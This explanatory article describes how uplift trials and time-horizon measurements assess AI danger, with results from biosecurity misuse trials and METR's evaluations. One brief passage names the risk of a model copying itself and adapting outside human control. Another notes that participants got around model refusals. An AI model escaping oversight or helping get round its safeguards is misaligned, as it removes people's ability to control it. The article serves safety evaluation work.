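# Uplift Studies and Time-Horizon Measurements in AI Safety Assessment

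## What the two measurements are and what question each answers

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an artificial intelligence (AI) model than without it. A time-horizon measurement finds how long a task a model can complete on its own, based on the time skilled humans take to do it. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments use both to judge whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

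### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between people's performance on a task with an AI model and without it. Researchers usually estimate it with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people or tasks to AI access or no AI access and compare the results on an endpoint, the outcome they chose in advance for judging the trial. The group without the model, called the control arm, normally keeps ordinary internet access because a person without an AI model would still have a search engine. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled, in which case their better results would prove little about the model.

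Uplift can't be calculated from a model's own test score. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 laboratory questions correctly, and people who use it also score 80. If people with only a search engine score 78, the uplift is 2 questions, because nearly all the model's information was already online. If they score 30, the uplift is 50 questions, even though the model's own score is still 80.

Testers had shown that OpenAI's GPT-4 would give out information relevant to biological weapons, but not that it made the information easier to get than the internet did. The company's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) therefore defined the risk as improvement over existing resources.

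Test scores and uplift can diverge in practice too. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. That summer, the research group Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into a group with language models and a group with only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on basic wet-lab work, meaning work with physical materials in a laboratory. The models showed signs of helping at individual steps but did not significantly affect whether novices completed all three core tasks, according to a February 2026 post from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

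One possible reason is that this kind of trial measures the model and its user together. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though pictures of an experiment might have helped the models diagnose what had gone wrong. More practised users might have got more out of the same models, so the trial may have understated what the models could contribute. The exam questions may also have overstated that contribution, since answering a question about a failed experiment requires no hands-on lab skill.

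### Time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% by default). To measure it, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a fixed collection of tasks, called a task suite. Their results are the human baseline. The model attempts the same tasks without human help, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures to estimate the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

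*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gives examples of tasks of different lengths. A 3-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working only from examples. An 8-hour task is to rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster.

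*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty. Because the horizon is given in hours, readers easily mistake it for the time a model spends working. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes the tasks it gets right several times faster than a human would.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. A model might run all night on small chores and still have a short horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier failures can understand.

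Because the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, an employer could not safely give a model every task shorter than its horizon. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at around 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or higher.

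The human in the comparison is skilled but lacks background knowledge of the project, as a freelance contractor or new hire would. The tasks come mainly from software and AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's time-horizon chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI systems can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, though people have cited it in arguments about both.

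### Assisted and autonomous capability

Uplift and time horizons are relevant to different dangers. Uplift measures assisted capability, where a person does the task with the model's help, and a time horizon measures autonomous capability, or what the model can do alone.

Misuse risk depends mainly on uplift. A novice trying to make a biological weapon supplies the intent and does the physical work, so the concern is how much further they get with the model than without it. A model with a short time horizon could still give them the one piece of advice they lacked. A model that can finish a day's programming alone may be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

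Time horizons are relevant to the risks of models working without people. Kwa and colleagues name two such risks, that a model could develop weapons autonomously and that it could copy itself and adapt outside human control. Either would require the model to complete a long series of dependent steps and recover from mistakes along the way. Success on METR's longer tasks is some evidence of that ability, although those tasks are much tidier than real-world tasks.

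AI research itself involves both kinds of capability. Evaluators use the term AI R&D acceleration for how much AI systems speed up AI development. The concern is that this acceleration could bring dangerous abilities before developers and governments are prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to estimate it at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there. They concluded that progress, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

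A time horizon does not convert directly into a speed-up, because someone who works with a model still spends time writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing some parts by hand. METR points out that researchers would have to measure all of this, for instance from screen recordings, before they could calculate a speed-up.

Developers use such results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards. A threshold might concern how much a model helps novices, which calls for evidence about uplift, or whether it can do research unaided, for which a time horizon is more relevant.

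Both kinds of evidence depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In its GPT-4 study, OpenAI trained participants to use the model and gave the biology experts among them a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. METR tries different supporting software for a model on a small development set of tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set.

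### Origins and main evaluators

The first uplift studies to attract wide notice concerned biological weapons. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers and write a plan over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI published its own study in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. METR's time horizon followed in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with an earlier proposal to rate AI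 systems by the length of task they can handle, which they turned into a measurement using 170 tasks and 13 models released since 2019. The best of those models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They also reported a doubling time of about seven months for the best models' horizon. AI developers have long since replaced all the models in these studies, which are now useful mainly for their methods and as a starting point for later comparisons.

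METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California. It publishes time horizons for publicly released models, runs trials of AI assistance in software work, and assesses risks inside AI companies when they allow it. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company for access. That objection is strongest for work like the Anthropic assessment. METR can test publicly available models without special permission, and it has released the analysis code and data behind its time horizons.

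The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It tests advanced models, some before release, for abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Developers also run many tests on their own models, which means that a company with a product to release is measuring that product's danger.

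### Chance and the 95% interval

Both measurements come from samples, either of the people who might use a model or of the tasks it might attempt, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different answer. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If a trial puts uplift at 5 percentage points with an interval from −8 to +18, the data are consistent with the model helping a good deal, having no effect or making performance worse. When the interval excludes zero, researchers conventionally call the difference statistically significant. A result that is not significant does not prove that the model had no effect.

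Chance produces larger percentage differences between groups when the groups are small. If half of all people succeed at a task with or without a model, a group of ten with the model and a group of ten without it will still differ by two or more successes about half the time. That looks like an uplift (or a loss) of at least 20 percentage points. With a hundred people in each group, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

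The RAND study had only four teams in its control arm. It also included a few extra teams, one of which knew language models well but lacked a background in biology or in planning operations. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding regular teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered much more than whether it had a model. With so few teams, chance differences in their members could have hidden a real effect of the models or produced a false one. OpenAI's study was larger, with 100 participants, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was enough to detect only very large effects. The study therefore could not rule out a smaller uplift.

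Time-horizon measurements usually have too few tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the existing results, recalculating the horizon for each, and discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%. Its estimate for the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the width of this interval to the model's success on some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to determine an upper limit.

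An interval of this kind covers only chance variation in which tasks or volunteers the researchers sampled. It does not account for tasks that differ consistently from real work, or for volunteers who behave unlike the people a safety policy is meant to stop. Those differences affect external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers measured it. A larger sample would narrow the interval without making the tasks or volunteers more realistic.

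## How to design an uplift trial

Designing an uplift trial begins with a threat model, a description of who might misuse an AI model, what they would try to do and what resources they have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Three of the four scenarios featured a lone attacker with $7,500. That description settles several later decisions: participants should work alone, should not be specialists, and must plan within a small budget.

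Each trial covers only the pathway to harm that its designers choose. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on unstudied pathways.

### Participants

Novices are the easiest group to recruit and far outnumber experts. The Active Site laboratory trial, reported in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Amazon's study used people with a little training. Its biology participants needed at least one college course in a life science but could not have finished a degree in one. These two limits exclude people who would probably fail however much help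 they got, as well as people who might succeed without any.

Experts are a different concern. A trained microbiologist may need a model only to fill a gap in a neighbouring field, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that experts may use AI to bridge such gaps. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and a senior author of the Active Site trial, considers trials with experts essential but much harder to run. In his METR post on the trial, he points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and research with dangerous applications demands more oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

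Testing participants in teams makes sense when the threat is an organised group, but each team then counts as a single observation. RAND tested 36 people in 12 teams of three, which gave it only 12 results to compare.

Volunteers also lack an attacker's motives. Researchers can partly make up for this by paying them. Hong and colleagues, for example, paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. But Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives also give participants in the control arm a reason to cheat.

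### The control arm

If the control group has only the internet, the trial measures everything the model adds to ordinary search. If the control group has an older model instead, the trial measures what the new model adds to what people can already get, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before a launch.

Comparing a new model only with an older one can hide small increases that accumulate. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by 3 percentage points, every launch looks minor, but together they add 15 points. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three arms (internet only, older model, new model) would measure both the new model's total uplift and its increase over the older model, but it would need 50% more participants than a two-arm trial.

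An internet-only control group has become difficult to set up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI features, so controls may use AI without meaning to. Active Site blocked AI summaries and all known chatbots on the devices and the network. It also let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. These restrictions made the comparison cleaner, but the controls used a version of the internet that ordinary users no longer see.

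### Tasks and safe stand-ins

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory and recommends that a task have five properties. Most importantly, it should be safe even if participants make mistakes. It should be "resolving", meaning that few or no controls can finish it. It should represent what the imagined attacker would do, with equipment the attacker would have. It should divide into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Its outcome should be objective, such as a measured quantity of a product rather than an observer's impression.

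Active Site's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team chose materials that could not combine into anything dangerous. Unlike a real attacker, participants did not have to buy supplies, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process.

Trials can also be in silico, meaning that participants work only on a computer or on paper. Amazon could ask participants about real weapons because nobody would build anything, but its graders had to estimate whether each plan would work. A laboratory trial can show whether people succeed, but only at a harmless substitute task.

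### Safeguards, training and time

Researchers must decide whether the model in the trial may refuse dangerous requests. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block such requests. A trial of this kind shows what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed. A trial with safeguards on tests the product people can actually get, but a low result may only mean that the volunteers did not try hard to get around the refusals. A real attacker might also use software that lets the model plan and operate other tools. Such software can enable help that the model alone would restrict, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Amazon tested a model before release, added safeguards where the results were worrying, and repeated the test.

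Designers face a similar choice about whether to train participants. A trial with untrained participants measures how much people get from a model today, while one with trained participants comes closer to measuring what they might get after years of practice. Paskov and colleagues quote an expert who complained that studies often conflate the two. Active Site gave everyone four hours of general training in using language models before assigning them to an arm, so that both arms started with the same preparation.

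More time makes a trial more realistic, particularly in biology, where cells take days to grow and beginners need several attempts. Active Site's trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, whereas the task at Los Alamos took about three days. But in a longer trial, more people drop out, participants have more chances to share what they have learned, and the models may change before it ends.

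### Endpoint, grading and registration

The endpoint can be success at the whole job or at part of it. Active Site chose success at all three core tasks because someone who fails at any one of them cannot build a virus. That endpoint is close to the harm in question, but few novices reach it. More novices succeed at individual tasks, but those successes are weaker evidence of danger.

The definition of success also affects the results. At Los Alamos, three of the five controls and four of the five people with a model completed every step within two attempts. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended protein for only two of the controls and three of those with a model.

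Participants always know whether they are using a chatbot, but graders can be kept from knowing. At Active Site, two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two arms' samples before other staff assessed them. Amazon had at least four experts score each plan without knowing whether a model had helped, and called in another when two scores were far apart. Blind grading works better for laboratory samples than for written plans, because graders may recognise a chatbot's style in a plan.

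Randomisation can't stop participants' expectations from affecting their effort. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, either manually or with AI agents. The agents saved time, but the participants knew when they had help and may have behaved differently because of it. The researchers published detailed session logs so that others could look for signs of this.

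Researchers register the endpoint and analysis in advance so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and a detailed analysis plan before anyone learned which participants had used AI. But on the second day they added an easier passing mark for the warm-up task because few people had passed. After the trial they also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to make more. They made this second change before unblinding, so they could not have known which arm it would favour.

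### The analysis

The main analysis should include everyone assigned to an arm, even those who dropped out. Otherwise the two groups may no longer be comparable.

Trials with many endpoints also need a precaution against false positives. Even if a model has no effect, a study that tests 20 endpoints at the 5% threshold will find one significant difference on average. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides that threshold by the number of tests. This makes false positives rarer but real effects harder to detect. Hong and colleagues tested several individual tasks without a correction, arguing that each involved a distinct skill.

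A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Amazon therefore required both statistical significance and a gain of at least 10% of the scoring scale in each of two comparisons. The first compared plans written with the model to plans other people wrote without it. The second compared plans one group wrote without the model to the same group's revisions, made with the model the next day. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement in the second comparison could have come from the extra day of work. The rule is also strict, because a model that helped people write a plan but not revise one would not meet it.

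### How many participants a trial needs

Power is the probability that a trial will find a statistically significant difference if the model has a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that 7% of controls succeed and the researchers want to be able to detect a doubling to 14%. A standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

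Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The middle term represents chance variation in the two arms and equals 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.1855. The squared difference between the rates is 0.07², or 0.0049. So n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1855 ÷ 0.0049, or about 300 people per arm.

With about 76 people per arm, as in the Active Site trial, the same formula gives 80% power only for a rise from 7% to roughly 23% or more. Many trials are smaller. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With two arms, that would be about 55 per arm, which is enough to detect a rise from 7% to about 26% with the same power.

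| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference (percentage points) | Risk ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.0 | about 770 |
| 7% | 9.8% | 2.8 | 1.4 | about 1,540 |
| 7% | 14% | 7 | 2.0 | about 300 |
| 7% | 23% | 16 | 3.3 | about 75 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.2 | about 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 | 1.4 | about 90 |

Active Site calculated its sample size in advance, assuming that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Those rates required about 75 people per arm for 90% power with a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement. But 6.6% of controls completed the core tasks. The planners had expected 58.5% of controls to complete the DNA task and 42% to complete the virus task, both more than three times the actual rates. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted overall rates of 12% for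 controls and 27% for the AI group, which would have required about 115 people per arm.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here meant a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could mislead a young field. At that threshold, the trial to detect a doubling from 7% would need about 500 people per arm instead of 300.

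Romero-Severson and colleagues argue, by contrast, that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail where participants go wrong and how the model affects them. They suggest that about 100 people in the AI group would be a reasonable start if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure. But with 100 people, there is a 37% chance that an event with a 1% probability per person never occurs. Detailed observation can explain how a model helps, but a developer also needs to know how much it helps when deciding whether to add safeguards.

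### Null results and evidence of no effect

Researchers must decide how large an effect would matter before they can treat a null result (one that is not statistically significant) as evidence that a model has no important effect. The whole 95% interval must then fall below that size.

In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the controls, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. The absolute difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7, so the trial is still good evidence against a 15-point increase, Righetti's example of a larger uplift that future trials might find.

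If 7% of people succeeded with or without the model, a trial would need about 210 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 7-point increase. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers make clear which effects their uplift studies have enough power to detect. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a null result is evidence against a large effect or the study lacked the power to detect one.

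### Absolute difference, risk ratio and time saved

The absolute difference is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it. The risk ratio is the rate with the model divided by the rate without it. A model that raises success from 1% to 3% has a risk ratio of 3, but only 2 more people in 100 succeed. A model that raises success from 50% to 60% has a risk ratio of 1.2, but 10 more people in 100 succeed. A developer could make the first model look harmless by reporting only the difference, or the second by reporting only the ratio.

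For misuse, the absolute difference in success rates is usually more informative than the ratio, because multiplying it by the number of people who might try gives the number of additional successes. The ratio is useful for extrapolating to a harder task, though this assumes that the model raises the success rate by the same proportion on both tasks. Trials should report both measures, along with the success rate in each arm.

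Time saved is a third measure and can show an effect when success rates do not. If everyone in both arms eventually finishes, but people with the model take two days instead of six, the success rates are equal even though the model saved four days. Saving time matters a great deal for paid work but may matter less for an attacker without a deadline, unless a shorter project is also harder for police to discover.

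A large time saving on one step can also be a small saving overall. If a model halves the time for a step that takes up a tenth of a project's time, the project becomes only 5% shorter. Participants who never finish are another difficulty because they have no finishing time to average. Hong and colleagues included everyone by comparing how long participants went without success during the fixed study period. By this measure, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

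### When few people succeed

When few participants complete a task, the simplest response is to count partial progress too. Hong and colleagues registered a partial goal, or milestone, for each task, and later divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. They estimated how much more likely a person with AI was to reach a later step. This uses information from everyone who made some progress, whereas counting only completion treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started.

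The drawback of measuring individual steps is a weaker connection to the harm, since a model might help people begin without helping with the step that stops nearly all of them. Results from successive steps are also correlated. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but a group that gets more people through the first step will tend to be ahead at later ones too, so the 21 results amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence.

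Bayesian pooling combines the results from several tasks. A Bayesian analysis starts from a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and adjusts it to fit the data. In Hong and colleagues' version, the tasks share an average effect, and the analysis pulls each task's estimate towards that average, moving the estimates for tasks with little data the most.

Pooling results across tasks can noticeably change the conclusion. The raw risk ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, but the pooled estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) because the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling is reasonable if the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be informative about another. But if AI helps with growing cells and not with assembling DNA, the average hides the lack of progress on DNA assembly, which is the most important obstacle. The researchers also chose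 this method after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it provides weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

### How trials go wrong

*Controls use AI.* Signs of this include chatbot visits in the device logs, admissions in exit surveys and a control arm that does better than expected. Controls' use of AI makes the model's effect look smaller. If a fifth of controls used the model and benefited fully, the control arm's success rate would rise from 7% to 8.4%, and the trial would need about 490 people per arm instead of 300. At Active Site, 4 of 76 controls admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit AI use without losing their pay, and keeping the arms apart, since controls can pick up advice from participants who have a model. In software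 trials, some developers now refuse to work without AI.

*Participants drop out.* Attendance records show this, and it is most damaging when one arm loses more people than the other or different kinds of people. If struggling controls go home, the control arm looks stronger than it was. Active Site lost 25 of its 153 participants to early departure or low attendance, in nearly equal numbers from each arm. The main analysis counted them as having failed, and the difference between the arms in success at growing cells was not quite significant. It was significant among those who stayed.

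*Participants use the model poorly.* Chat logs may contain vague questions, few follow-ups or no images. It is hard to tell poor use from poor advice. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. On the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Righetti notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. He treats trials as one of several sources of evidence.

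*The task is too easy or too hard.* This is easiest to see in the control arm. If nearly all controls succeed, the model has little room to help, and if nearly everyone in both arms fails, there are too few successes to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, although staff had also helped people who got stuck. Active Site's combined endpoint was too hard for a trial of its size. A larger pilot would give a better estimate of the control success rate, which the sample-size calculation depends on.

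*The model changes or goes out of date.* A developer may alter a model or its filters during a trial without announcing it. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. Researchers can ask the developer to keep a fixed version available. Active Site instead gave its AI group new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. This kept the trial more current, but meant that it measured the effect of a changing set of models rather than a single one.

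A model kept fixed throughout a trial may still be obsolete by the time the results are published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the population, task, type of AI access, comparison group, period and size of effect in a single claim, and add that any broader claim needs more evidence. Active Site's claim would then be about novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, not about AI and biology in general.

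### Speed, staff and cost

Righetti's main practical lesson is that careful trials take too long for commercial release schedules. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. He proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from launches, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model are reliable. This plan works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't take those copies back.

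He found that skilled staff were scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to his figures for two sets of biology test questions, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But it took four people more than a year, much of it spent designing tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model with participants already recruited adds relatively little. He would like developers to pool their funding and build permanent teams, which would not have to start from scratch each time.

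Righetti also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Filters for dangerous requests probably take months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying result may have to delay a release or rush the work. He recommends deciding beforehand which results would require the safeguards.

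## What trials on misuse have found

In February 2026, two research groups published trials of how much AI models help novices with biology that an attacker could misuse. The trials used many of the same models but had different results. In the laboratory trial, novices with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet. In the other, which used written and programming tasks, novices with models were more than three times as accurate as those without.

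### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site ran the laboratory trial, in which 77 people used models and the internet and 76 used only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, but few had much laboratory experience. On a 30-point scale of that experience, 84% scored 10 or less.

Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked, but only during the sessions, which gave them at most 156 hours over the eight weeks.

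Of the people with access to models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the controls. People with access to models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
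| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA (extra task) | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of the 64 with models succeeded, compared with 40 of the 64 without. Those who succeeded with models also needed fewer attempts, a median of three compared with four.

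Hong and colleagues estimated from their pooled analysis that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate also covers tasks that were not in the trial. If 20% of novices could do a task with only the internet, about 28% could do it with a model, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. This is evidence against a tripling of success rates, but it does not rule out a doubling. The analysis gives an 86% probability that models help at all.

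Models seem to have helped people get further in tasks they did not finish. In the DNA task, 29% of people with models and 24% of controls reached the partial goal of one correct or nearly correct product. But fewer people with models reached the full goal of two perfect products. Across the four main tasks, the estimated probability that models helped people reach a later step ranged from 81% to 96%.

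Individual ability also mattered. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 2% of controls would have done both. Instead, 6.6% did both and also grew cells, so the successes were concentrated in a few capable people. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of growing cells. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so randomly assigning one or two strong participants to the other arm could have changed which arm came out ahead.

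The pilot at Los Alamos was much smaller, with five people using OpenAI's o1 model and five using only the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three people with the model and one without it completed the task on the first attempt. Most of the difference arose on the second of the three days. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the gap narrowed to one person.

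The pilot is more useful for showing how models can hinder a beginner. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text-based model used in the main comparison seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Novices at the computer

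*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

Ten of the 57 participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two conditions, usually for a single long task. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many questions to 13 hours for the longest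 task.

People with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. They rise faster than accuracy does, so the headline wording, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, overstates the gain. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and people with models scored higher on seven of the eight task sets.

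The gains were large on the tests closest to practical virology. On a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. On a test about working with human pathogens, they scored 41% with models and 10% without. Zhang and colleagues also had experts' scores on four of the written tests. Novices with models beat the experts on three of them, including the troubleshooting test, where the experts scored 22%.

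The comparison with experts was unequal. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models, while novices had up to 90 minutes. The result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match an expert working quickly on some written problems, but not that models give novices an expert's overall ability.

All the written-test results come from ten people, and typically only two attempted each question. That is enough to show a large effect among those ten, but not to measure how much the effect varies in the wider population. Some participants also found questions from two of the public tests online. On one of these tests, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people and models work well together on open-ended problems. But the set had only 18 questions,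 and answers found online may have raised the novices' score.

Safeguards did not seem to hinder participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting around them. AI models produced this figure by labelling participants' written comments, so it counts anyone who did not mention difficulty as having had none. The same labelling recorded model refusals for 22% of controls, who were not supposed to be using a model, which suggests that the labels are unreliable. Some safeguards clearly worked, since two of four models refused most or all of the prompts when the researchers gave them the long virology task without a human.

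### Why the results differ

Better models can't explain the larger effect in the computer study, because participants in both trials had access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 became available halfway through the computer study, and few participants there used it.

Small samples probably explain only part of the difference. Active Site's trial had too little power to detect a doubling in its main endpoint, but its pooled estimate uses more of the data and can be compared with the computer study. If accuracy without models is 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval implies that models multiplied accuracy by about 2.4 to 5.3. This barely overlaps with Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task, 0.74 to 2.62. The comparison is rough because the possible increase depends on how many people succeed without help. In the cell-growing task,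 55% of controls succeeded, so even a perfect model could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8.

Another explanation is that laboratory work needs hands-on skill that text can't easily teach. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle equipment without contaminating a sample. Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while controls became more convinced that models would have helped them.

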